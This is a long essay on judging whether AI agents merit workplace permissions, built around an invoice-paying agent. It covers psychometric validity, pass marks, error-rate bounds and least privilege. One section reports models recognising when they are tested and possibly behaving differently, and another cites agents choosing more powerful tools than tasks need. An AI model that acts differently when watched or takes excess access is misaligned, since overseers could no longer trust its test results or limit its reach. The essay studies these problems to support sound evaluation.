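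Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up. In his analysis of four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A second dimension seems to separate long chains of reasoning from broad recall. But the later group had only four models, and even random scores for so few would produce a large first factor. Zhu's leaderboard data from July 2026 show a single dominant factor again.

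If one general factor explains most of the differences between models' scores, an ability profile is less useful for choosing between agents than for choosing tasks for one agent. Language and planning scores could correlate perfectly across models even if every model were much better at language. That gap would matter when choosing tasks, but factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share.

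Prunty and colleagues didn't run this check on their eight dimensions, which reflect what the questions demand and not which models answered them correctly.

### Does a score mean the same for a person and a model?

Suppose a firm knows from experience that clerks who score 80% on a checking test match about 98% of invoices correctly. An agent also scores 80%. If the agent matches about 98% of invoices too, the score means the same for both. If it matches 85%, the firm can't use what it has learned from clerks to interpret the agent's score.

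Psychologists call the underlying property measurement invariance. They usually check it between groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to AI. If *X* is a test-taker's set of answers, ξ is the true level of the ability and *g* is the group, invariance requires that:

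F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of answers. The equation means that among test-takers with the same true ability *y*, knowing whether one is a person or a model doesn't help predict the answers. A common way to check is to model the score on each item *i* as:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The loading λᵢ is how much the score on item i rises with ability, the intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ability is zero, and εᵢ is noise. Researchers estimate the loadings and intercepts separately for each group and compare them. A calculator, for example, might raise an agent's intercept on every multiplication item, so an agent and a clerk with the same total score could have very different abilities. A weaker kind of invariance requires only the loadings to match.

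Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on AI to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to develop tests for AI from scratch and to work out which traits AI models have, some of which may overlap with human traits. Because this is a position paper whose worked example is a personality test, it gives stronger support for checking invariance than for concluding that ability tests fail.

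#### Personality tests

The evidence against using human personality tests on models is fairly strong. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three language models took a standard personality inventory. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, a bias of up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers also didn't fall into the five groups that people's answers do.

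Reliability figures can hide this. In the same study, answers to some scales were consistent with each other even though the five-trait model fitted them badly. Sühr and colleagues also point out that a model that always picks the same option can look like an average person. Many inventories reverse the scoring of some statements, so identical answers cancel out and the total lands near the middle. An organisation shouldn't use such an inventory to decide whether an agent is conscientious enough to handle money.

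#### Ability tests

The most useful evidence about abilities comes from comparing which questions are hard for people with which are hard for models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models questions from four exams, where each question's difficulty for people was already known. They used the simple item response formula to estimate how difficult each question was for the models, then compared the difficulty rankings for people and models.

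| Exam | Questions | Correlation between human and model difficulty | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

The low correlations partly reflect how easy the exams were for the models. About three quarters of the medical questions were easy for nearly all the models, so difficulty varied little. The SAT data also classify questions only as easy, medium or hard. But the last column shows that many questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones don't separate models at all.

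Few questions were easy for people but hard for the models. Among the third of questions that people found easiest, the share that most models got wrong was no higher than 1.3% on any exam. At least on exam questions, the errors from using human difficulty to predict model difficulty are mostly overestimates.

This is a problem for job analysis because experts set the required level of an ability by thinking about people. A task they rate at level 4 because most clerks struggle with it may be trivial for an agent. Zhou and colleagues rate demands from written descriptions, which depends less on how often people succeed, but they still use ideas about human difficulty to define the levels.

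No study seems to have given people and agents with equal ability scores the same work and compared the results. An organisation can avoid some of this problem by setting required levels from agents' results on its own tasks, without using human scores, because a score then doesn't have to mean the same for agents and people.

Whether a score means the same thing for two models still matters, because the developer may replace the model inside the agent. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A model that is good at law can therefore get a higher average than one that is much better at chemistry. After an update, an agent might keep the same average but have different strengths.

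### Do ability scores predict performance at work?

Employers use cognitive tests that look nothing like the job because general ability predicts job performance in many occupations. Ability scores for AI need similar evidence that they predict performance. To be valid, they must predict an agent's performance on realistic work better than an overall score does, and they must make predictions more accurate than a short trial of the task does alone.

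Zhu ran the largest test of the first comparison, using a public leaderboard with 421 configurations that had enough scores. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu used the 96 configurations that had results for all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks represent paid or practical work, including GDPval's professional assignments, a set of command-line tasks and a banking test.

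The method was to hide one of these four benchmarks and predict its scores from the other 11, using either the average of the 11 scores or three factors extracted from them. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. The three factors explained 80.8%, with a typical error of 0.43 standard deviations. For comparison, release date and size explained 45.9% of the variation.

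With the linear statistical methods that fitted best, the factors did slightly better than the average, and the improvement is probably real. It was clear for three of the four work benchmarks and uncertain for the other. With methods based on decision trees, which made larger errors overall, the average did better than the factors.

The result also supports job analysis only indirectly. The three factors are statistical summaries, not named abilities such as number facility, so the study shows only that using several numbers works better than using one. When Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so hiding all four at once would have been a harder test.

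The same data failed Zhu's structural test because the work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. Zhu explains that a small amount of extra information can improve predictions without being enough to form a factor. A supplier who describes an ability test as "validated" should therefore say which kind of check it passed.

Tests that resemble the job may predict performance better than general ones. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Wan and colleagues, who built benchmarks for particular occupations and used them to predict ten models' GDPval scores. In most comparisons, these benchmarks predicted the scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. Ten models is a small sample, but the result supports testing an accounts agent on accounts work rather than on abstract puzzles.

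Organisations also need predictions that hold for future models. Kearns tested something close to this by fitting his predictions to the lowest 80% of models' scores on each set of puzzles, then predicting the top 20%. His method treats test scores as imperfect measures of several abilities that each depend partly on model size. It predicted more accurately than an existing method that summarises the scores without allowing for measurement error. This is encouraging for estimating abilities carefully, but he was still predicting scores on multiple-choice puzzles.

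#### Benchmarks and real work

All of these studies predicted only other benchmark scores. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) separates a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty, which comes from the conditions in which people and AI models do the work. It classifies existing benchmarks and finds that those that get the most attention largely lack organisational conditions. Where these conditions do appear, they take only a few forms.

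An ability score could predict benchmark results perfectly and still be a poor guide to how an agent handles workplace problems. In the accounts department, for example, an invoice may be simple to match but arrive before the warehouse has recorded the delivery, or two managers may each think the other has to approve it.

No study seems to have compared ability scores with a direct trial as predictors of an agent's errors. Researchers would need a few dozen agents. They would record each agent's ability profile, its overall score and its results in a direct trial on, say, 200 past invoices, then see which of the three best predicted its errors over the next few months. A firm with one agent couldn't run this study, but a software company whose customers use many different agents could.

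### Abilities that nobody tests

Prunty and colleagues explain that hiring concentrates on what distinguishes one candidate from another, because adult candidates usually share basic abilities. An employer may test a clerk's arithmetic but won't check whether the clerk understands that an invoice still exists after someone puts it in a drawer. However, an AI model can know far more facts than any person and still lack a basic ability that nobody thought to list.

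An agent could therefore have an accurate score for every ability on the list and still fail for a reason the list doesn't cover. To check for this, an organisation can look at which cases the agent fails. If the list is adequate, most failures will be on cases that demand more than the agent's measured level, so many failures on cases well within that level mean the list is incomplete.

For example, an agent's profile might predict that it will mismatch 10 of 1,000 invoices, but it actually mismatches 50, and 35 of those have handwritten corrections. The list of abilities probably left out reading a correction as a replacement for the printed figure. This check can find gaps only in cases that come up, so it can never prove that the list is complete.

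The evidence for such gaps is mostly indirect. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly changed models' scores. Employers would not test whether a clerk can still add up an invoice when the supplier's name changes. Sühr and colleagues cite other studies in which models were sensitive to the order of the answer options, or did better when the right answer was a common phrase. Much of this research tested older models, and current ones may be more consistent.

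An organisation can check its own agent's ability scores with little effort by rerunning past invoices that the agent handled correctly, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the supplier's name or the order of the columns. New mistakes would be a reason to distrust the scores.

Another basic ability is recognising when an answer might be wrong. A clerk who is unsure about a payment will usually ask. Li and colleagues argue that models lack this ability. They asked each model to rate the difficulty of the exam questions and checked whether it rated the ones it got wrong as harder. The average AUROC for the 21 models was 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5 did best, at 0.67.

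But these ratings are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the researchers asked how hard the questions would be for students and showed the models the correct answers. How well a model estimates students' difficulties might have little to do with how well it identifies its own doubtful answers. It would be better to ask an agent how confident it is in each invoice match and compare its confidence with its mistakes.

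Few exam questions are easy for people but hard for models, but that is not very reassuring either, because exams are designed to separate candidates and so contain few questions about what every candidate can do. The profiles that Prunty and colleagues produced also have known gaps, since they had to leave out attention and the ability to remember to do something later.

### Performance under test and in ordinary use

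Personnel psychologists distinguish maximum performance from typical performance. Maximum performance is what people can do when they know they are being assessed and try hard for a short time. Typical performance is what they do from day to day. In people, the two correlate only moderately, at about 0.4, and ability is more closely related to maximum performance. An ability test measures something close to maximum performance, but permissions apply to everyday work.

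Agents don't get bored, so some of the reasons people perform differently on tests and at work may not apply to them, but other reasons might. Test cases tend to be short and tidy, while an agent at work may have spent hours on a messy queue. A model may also recognise signs of a test and act differently because of them.

An agent passes this check if it does about as well on ordinary work as on an announced test of similar difficulty. It fails if the gap is large in either direction. If the agent does worse on ordinary work, the test gave the manager too much confidence in it, and if it does worse on the test, the organisation may underestimate what it could do with the access it has.

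Recent models often show signs of recognising tests. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a recent model very often considered that it might be under evaluation, though this was in tests of how the model behaves, not how well it does office work.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. In its audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity for signs of this awareness, and another AI model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

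These percentages don't show whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but a high rate of awareness makes it harder to confirm that it does.

Ability scores may be less sensitive to prompting than behaviour is. Li and colleagues told models to answer exam questions as a weak, average or strong student would, and this usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The study didn't test whether a model would hide an ability for some other reason, and its models are older than Mythos 5.2.

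Questionnaires seem much more sensitive. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which models shifted towards socially desirable answers as they answered more questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models. Asking an agent whether it follows payment rules is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether it does.

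An accounts department could compare an agent's performance in announced tests and in normal work by adding past invoices with known answers to its usual queue. The department should remove obvious clues, such as a file called "test_17", and make sure the planted invoices can't trigger real payments. If the agent gets 98% of similar invoices right in an announced test but 92% of the planted ones, and the gap is too large to be chance, the manager should rely on the lower figure. Inspecting a random sample of the agent's real work would also help, because planted invoices can still look artificial.

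### The case for using ability scores anyway

Despite these doubts, the best argument for using ability scores is that trying the agent on each task can't cover every future task, or even every version of a current one. An invoice may or may not involve a foreign currency, a partial delivery, a discount, a credit note, a missing order number or new bank details. These six features give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and ten would give 1,024. Some combinations may never have occurred in the firm's records.

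Prunty and colleagues make this argument about workplaces in general. Organisations have limited time for testing, so an agent will almost certainly face combinations of demands that no test included. If its abilities explain its successes and failures, they can also help predict how it will perform on a new combination.

They add that predicting an agent's failures can matter more than reducing them. Suppose one agent makes mistakes on 5% of invoices, nearly all of them in foreign currencies, and another makes mistakes on 3%, with no pattern. The manager can send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and let the first agent handle the rest. With the second agent, someone has to check every invoice or accept the errors.

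Trials are indeed incomplete, but the evidence that ability scores make up for what they miss is weaker. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings do help predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks, and Zhu found a small benefit from using several factors. But both studies predicted from one set of test questions to another, so neither shows that the predictions would hold in an accounts department.

Ability scores are also likely to be least reliable for the tasks that differ most from the tests, which is where the scores matter most to the argument. Such tasks are more likely to require an ability that nobody measured, or to be difficult for an agent in a way that the ratings don't reflect. A trial on past invoices is also incomplete, but it uses the firm's own documents and the agent's actual tools.

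Prunty and colleagues compare their scores to an aptitude assessment that helps an employer choose candidates, who still go through a probationary period. Current evidence supports relying on the scores to about that extent. An organisation can use them to decide which agents and tasks to try, and to make sure that a trial includes demanding cases. If the scores and the trial disagree about a task that the trial covered well, the organisation should rely on the trial result.

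## Setting the pass mark for a task

Someone has to decide what "good enough" means for a task before test results can show whether an agent meets that standard. Examining bodies regularly make this decision for people, mostly by relying on expert judgement. An organisation can use some of their methods for an agent. It can also test the agent on thousands of real cases and count the mistakes, which examiners can rarely do with people.

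This section uses one example throughout, and all its numbers are illustrative. An agent in the accounts department compares each supplier's invoice with the order and pays the invoice if they match.

### How examiners set a pass mark

The best-known procedure is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, examiners use it for the first stage of the US medical licensing examination and the UK General Medical Council's tests for doctors from abroad. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023) describes how expert judges imagine a borderline candidate and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. Judges who find this difficult can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many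 would answer the question correctly. The examiners average the estimates for each question, then add up the averages to get the pass mark.

Suppose three judges use the method to set a pass mark for clerks on a test of five invoices.

| Invoice | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple match | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Bulk discount | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
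| Partial delivery | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Duplicate of an earlier invoice | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fraudulent bank details | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Total | 3.50 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |

The pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, so a clerk needs four correct answers. Ricker measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the judges' totals, which here is 0.5 marks. Judge B alone would have let a clerk pass with three correct answers.

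Tavakol and colleagues report that judges using the Angoff method tend to overestimate how students will do on hard questions and underestimate how they will do on easy ones. The US National Academy of Education said the method depends on judgements that are "virtually impossible to make". *Insights into the Angoff method* describes research in which discussion brought judges' estimates closer to each other but no closer to the candidates' actual results.

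Defenders reply that no other method is as easy to use, technically sound and well researched. Judges can also be fairly consistent. In Tavakol and colleagues' own study, eight clinicians rated two 90-question tests taken by 358 final-year medical students. Their average ratings correlated strongly with the success rates that a statistical model predicted for borderline students. But consistent judges can still set the wrong standard, and different methods usually produce different pass marks for the same test. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* therefore treats setting a pass mark as making policy rather than applying a mathematical technique.

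### What "barely competent" could mean for an agent

Even for people, the borderline candidate is hard to define. *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (Assessment Strategies Inc., 2014) describes someone with the minimum knowledge and skills needed to perform at the level required for a licence. *Angoff anchor statements* (Burr, Zahra and colleagues, 2017) points out that such definitions can be circular, because the standard is whatever a minimally competent candidate achieves, and a minimally competent candidate is one who just meets the standard.

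Experienced examiners can partly avoid this circularity by remembering candidates who only just passed. Nobody has comparable experience with agents. Imagining a barely acceptable clerk instead could mislead a judge, because Li and colleagues found only weak correlations between the questions that are hard for people and those that are hard for language models. An agent might handle the partial delivery easily but accept the fraudulent bank details every time.

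The performance of the worst clerk the firm would keep is also a doubtful pass mark for an agent. A clerk who handles 50 invoices a day and gets 1% wrong makes about one mistake every two days. An agent with the same error rate that handles 5,000 a day makes about 50 mistakes a day, and the colleagues who used to notice the clerk's mistakes may not be able to keep up.

Burr and colleagues suggest asking judges what every candidate *should* achieve on each question, given its importance, instead of what a borderline candidate *would* achieve. This works better for agents because judges don't need to know which invoices an agent finds difficult. Fraudulent bank details are hard to spot, so the Angoff judges expected a borderline clerk to catch them only 45% of the time, but judges who considered the importance of catching them could require nearly 100%.

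Burr and colleagues suggest rating each question from 0 to 2 on its links to other knowledge, how often it comes up and the consequences of a mistake, then combining the ratings. However, equal weights can set the standard too low. A judge might give fraudulent bank details 0 for links, 0 for frequency and 2 for consequences, which is 2 out of 6, or a required standard of only 33%. Burr and colleagues also allow a separate minimum for high-stakes questions. This seems essential for payments, because without it a candidate who gets the first four invoices right passes the five-invoice test despite paying a fraudster on the fifth.

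An examination mark also differs from an error rate at work. A doctor who passes with 70% doesn't mistreat 30% of patients. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 18* (2026) explains that licensing bodies usually require education and supervised experience as well. A doctor can also look things up or ask a colleague. But an agent that gets 30% of a fair sample of real invoices wrong will probably get about 30% wrong in use. For an agent, "barely competent" is therefore best defined as the highest error rate the organisation can accept on that task.

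### Combining several ability scores

If the organisation has ability scores but no error rate yet, it needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose experts have weighted four abilities by how much of the invoice work depends on each, and the required level for every ability is 3.

| Ability | Weight | Agent's level |
|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 0.4 | 5 |
| Perceptual speed | 0.3 | 5 |
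| Number facility | 0.2 | 4 |
| Problem sensitivity | 0.1 | 1 |

Problem sensitivity, or noticing that something is wrong, has a low weight because few invoices are suspicious. The weighted average is (0.4 × 5) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.1 × 1) = 4.4, so the agent passes comfortably.

The average allows a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another. This is sometimes realistic. Prunty and colleagues give the example of someone who plans carefully to compensate for a poor memory for future tasks. They contrast this with driving, where excellent spatial reasoning doesn't help a person who hasn't learned to operate a car.

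Their suitability study uses a formula called the power mean that covers both cases. If *w*ₖ is the weight of ability *k*, *x*ₖ is the agent's score and the weights add up to 1, then:

M = (Σₖ wₖ xₖ^p)^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the weighted average. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score among the abilities with nonzero weight, which is the weakest-link rule.

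| Rule | *p* | Invoice agent's score | Result at a required level of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1 | 4.4 | Pass |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4.1 | Pass |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 3.4 | Pass |
| Stricter power mean | −2 | 2.7 | Fail |
| Weakest link | −∞ | 1 | Fail |

To decide which row to use, an organisation needs records of how the agent performs the task as well as test results. Prunty and colleagues treat *p* as the deployer's preference. Their study ranked systems against each other, and the choice of *p* made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of 18 work activities across the settings they tried. But changing *p* can reverse the result when an organisation is deciding whether a single agent passes.

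The effect of a geometric mean also depends on the scale of the scores. Prunty and colleagues use the geometric mean by default, after converting levels to a scale on which each extra level multiplies capability by about 2.7. A geometric mean on that scale is equivalent to an ordinary average of the original levels, so the invoice agent would score 4.4 again. An organisation that chooses a geometric mean because it sounds stricter should check which scale its scores are on.

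Changing the weights is a poor way to fix the average. If the other three weights kept their proportions, problem sensitivity would need a weight of about 0.47 before the average fell below 3. A weight that high would misrepresent work that is mostly reading and comparing.

The weakest-link rule catches the problem, but it is sensitive to measurement error. Suppose another agent's true level is 3.5 on all four abilities, and each score has a standard error of 0.5. Each score has about an 84% chance of reaching 3, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all four reach 3 is only about 50%. A longer list of abilities would make a false failure more likely. The rule can also reject an agent for a weakness that a calculator or another tool makes irrelevant.

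A reasonable compromise is to set a separate minimum for each ability essential to the task and average the scores for the rest. The invoice agent would then fail because it falls below the minimum for problem sensitivity. That would be a good reason to investigate before giving it access to money, though it wouldn't show how many fraudulent invoices the agent would pay.

### Testing the task directly

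A firm can estimate an agent's failure rate by giving it real invoices and checking every payment. If the agent handles 300 without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes get 300 in a row right by chance.

If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

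p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the exact bounds for 20 and 50 trials, and the same formula gives the others.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,750 | 0.08% |

Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000.

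An agent's error-free record is only as reliable as the checks used to find errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that none occurred. An accounts department that relies on suppliers' complaints to find an agent's errors will miss overpayments, since few suppliers report being overpaid. It should compare every trial payment with a known correct answer.

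Any failure makes the test longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI control policies in simulation, calculates how many trials are needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most 5%: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The firm should decide in advance when it will stop, because the bound no longer holds if it keeps testing until it happens to get a long enough clean run. Sequential tests are designed to allow early stopping, and *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot policies that needed up to 32% fewer trials.

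Some agents fail such a test even though their observed success rate is above the target. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records. It used half the cases to decide which answers a clinician should review, and the other half to test each combination of AI system and reviewer. A combination qualified only if the lower 95% bound on its reliability reached the target of 76%. The combination using the GLM-5.2 model had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%.

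Separating the two halves is important because a rule for choosing which cases to review usually looks better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues allowed for this by aiming five percentage points above each target at the first stage. Across the targets they tried, 95% of their rules then qualified, compared with 46% without the margin.

### How low the error rate has to be

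The acceptable error rate depends on what a mistake costs and what it costs to prevent one. Suppose a wrong payment costs the firm $5,000 on average, and a person can review an invoice for $4 and catch every error. Letting the agent pay without review saves $4 per invoice but adds an expected loss of *p* × $5,000. It is worthwhile only if:

p < 4 / 5,000 = 0.0008, or 0.08%

At a 1% error rate, mistakes would cost an average of $50 per invoice, so 300 clean trials are far too few. The firm needs about 3 / 0.0008 = 3,750 clean trials to bring the 95% upper bound on the error rate down to 0.08%.

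Having a person review every payment in these trials would cost $15,000. A firm that receives 200 invoices a month would also need almost 19 months to complete them, and the developer might replace the model before then.

A good agent could easily fail this test. If its true error rate were 0.02%, a quarter of the acceptable rate, it would have only about a 47% chance of processing 3,750 invoices without a mistake. A test planned to allow one mistake would need about 5,930 trials to reach the same bound. A firm willing to accept 80% confidence could stop after about 2,010 trials without a mistake, but it would run a greater risk of approving an agent that loses money.

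The acceptable error rate depends on the assumptions. If reviewers catch only 90% of errors, review is worth less, so the acceptable rate rises slightly, to 0.089%. If the agent only drafts payments and a bad draft costs $20 to correct, the rate rises to 20%, and 14 trials without an error are enough. The same agent could therefore qualify to draft payments after a morning's work but take more than a year to qualify to make them.

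Firms may also ignore costs to others when they set the threshold. In the economic model in *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), providers of agents that act inside users' accounts on digital platforms invest too little in safety because platforms and third parties bear some of the harm. The same reasoning applies to an accounts department. If each wrong payment costs the firm $5,000 and a supplier another $5,000, the threshold based on both losses is 0.04%, and showing that an agent meets it takes about 7,500 clean trials.

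The firm can send only the riskiest invoices to a person, provided that it can tell which those are. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy without review, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. These review rates assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, in which case no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. A firm that needs 99.92% should therefore test its reviewers too.

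Pass marks need updating. *Standard setting process*, from the US nurse anaesthetist certification body NBCRNA, recommends reviewing them as often as changes in the profession require. For the invoice agent, the threshold changes if the cost of an error or a review changes, but the firm can compare its existing trial results with the new threshold. A new model doesn't change the threshold, but it makes the old results unreliable, so the firm has to repeat the trials.

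### Where the arithmetic breaks

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future work. The cost threshold assumes that $5,000 is a fair average loss. Each of these three assumptions could easily be wrong for an agent that pays invoices.

#### Correlated errors

An agent that misreads one supplier's invoice layout will probably misread it every time. Suppose the 3,750 trials came from 75 suppliers with 50 invoices each. If the agent handled each supplier's invoices either all correctly or all wrongly, the firm would have only 75 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 4%.

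Real correlations are usually weaker. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of invoices per supplier and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,750 trials count as about 636 independent ones, and the bound is 0.47%, nearly six times the threshold. Chatrath and colleagues recommend calculating the bounds from whole groups of related cases, such as all those from one customer.

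Running an agent on the same invoice several times shows whether it is consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times with 15 models and found that agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another. But five runs of one invoice provide no information about other invoices. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating AI developers' reports of zero failures as if each attempt were independent. One such result, from OpenAI, came from repeated runs of a single task.

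Correlation between mistakes also affects how much a firm can lose at once. One misunderstanding could cause 1,000 wrong payments in a night and cost $5 million. The average loss per invoice might be the same as with scattered mistakes, but a small firm that could survive scattered mistakes could go bankrupt after losing $5 million in one night.

#### Unrepresentative trials

An archive of paid invoices leaves out the ones that clerks refused to pay. Suppose 1 in 500 incoming invoices has fraudulent bank details and the agent pays half of the fraudulent ones. Its error rate from fraud alone is 0.1%, which is above the threshold, but it could still get a perfect score on the archive.

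A random sample of incoming invoices would be better, but 3,750 of them would include only seven or eight frauds. If the agent caught all eight, its failure rate on frauds could still be as high as 31%. Testing it on 300 planted frauds would be more informative. If it caught them all, the upper bound on that rate would be 1%. Since 1 in 500 invoices is fraudulent, failures on frauds would then add at most 0.002 percentage points to the overall error rate.

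Even that result depends on fraudsters not changing their behaviour. Someone who finds a fake invoice that the agent will pay can send hundreds more like it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical guarantees for agents, warns that these depend on assumptions about how test results transfer to use, and that the tests don't check those assumptions.

#### Rare, severe losses

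*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as often heavy-tailed, meaning most do little harm but a few are catastrophic. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong payments cost $5,000 and the other costs $500,000. The average loss is then $9,950, and the acceptable error rate falls to 0.04%.

The trials are unlikely to reveal rare, large losses. If the overall error rate is 0.08% and one error in 100 costs $500,000, a mistake of that size would happen about once in 125,000 invoices. The firm therefore has to estimate the size of such losses from what the agent's access allows, such as the largest payment it can make.

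In a customer service benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. They left safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still score well on average. An organisation can likewise set a separate limit for severe errors. If trials can't show that the agent meets it, the organisation can restrict what the agent can do, for example by capping its payments.

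### When ability scores can shorten direct testing

Ability scores save the most time when they help rule an agent out. The invoice agent's level of 1 for problem sensitivity suggests that it will miss suspicious invoices, and the firm can check this with 20 planted fraudulent invoices before it spends $15,000 on a long trial. If the agent pays five of them, the firm can rule it out and skip the trial.

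Scores can also help the firm choose cases for the trial. If an agent is weak in number facility, the firm can include extra invoices with discounts and several currencies, then weight the results by how common each kind of invoice is. Testing this way usually finds problems sooner than testing a random sample of mostly simple invoices.

Using a high score instead of clean trials is much harder to justify. Even on familiar tasks, Zhou and colleagues' predictions from demand ratings were typically off by about one percentage point, which is more than 12 times the invoice agent's allowance of 0.08%. No published ability score appears precise enough to distinguish an agent that is wrong once in 500 invoices from one that is wrong once in 5,000.

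Scores are precise enough to be useful when the acceptable error rate is 10% or 20%. But testing a single task against a threshold that loose takes a few dozen trials at most, so using a score instead saves little work. The saving is worthwhile when an organisation has hundreds of small, low-risk tasks, such as sorting emails or drafting reminders. The organisation could test a sample of them directly and, if the scores predict those results well, rely on the scores for the rest.

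Ability scores can't replace direct testing for tasks where errors are expensive, hard to reverse or likely to attract fraud. They also can't replace retesting after an update to the agent's model. A drop in scores is a good reason to immediately stop the agent from making payments, but unchanged scores don't show that the new model would repeat the old one's 3,750 clean trials.

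## Granting, limiting and withdrawing permissions

After an agent passes a test, someone still has to decide which tools and data it may use. Security engineers usually start from the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current job requires. An agent that drafts payments only has to read invoices and save drafts, so it doesn't need bank credentials.

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task calls for it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of them chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) explores instructing agents to prefer the least powerful tool, and giving them extra training to use more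 powerful tools only as a last resort. Either might make bad choices rarer, but withholding the tools an agent doesn't need would prevent it from misusing them.

### Sensitivity and competence

Another common approach is to sort tools by the harm they could do. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) labels each tool by its type of action and its sensitivity. For example, it labels withdrawing money from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as high-sensitivity and leaving a channel on the messaging service Slack as moderate. An organisation can let an agent use the less sensitive tools freely and require approval for the rest. AEGIS, a system described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), holds high-risk actions until a person approves them and records each decision in a signed log.

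These labels describe the tool, not the agent using it, so an agent that gets one payment in 20 wrong would face the same approval rule as one that gets one in 5,000 wrong. Evidence of each agent's competence could help a manager decide whether a person has to check every payment it makes. But even high scores can't justify access that the task doesn't need.

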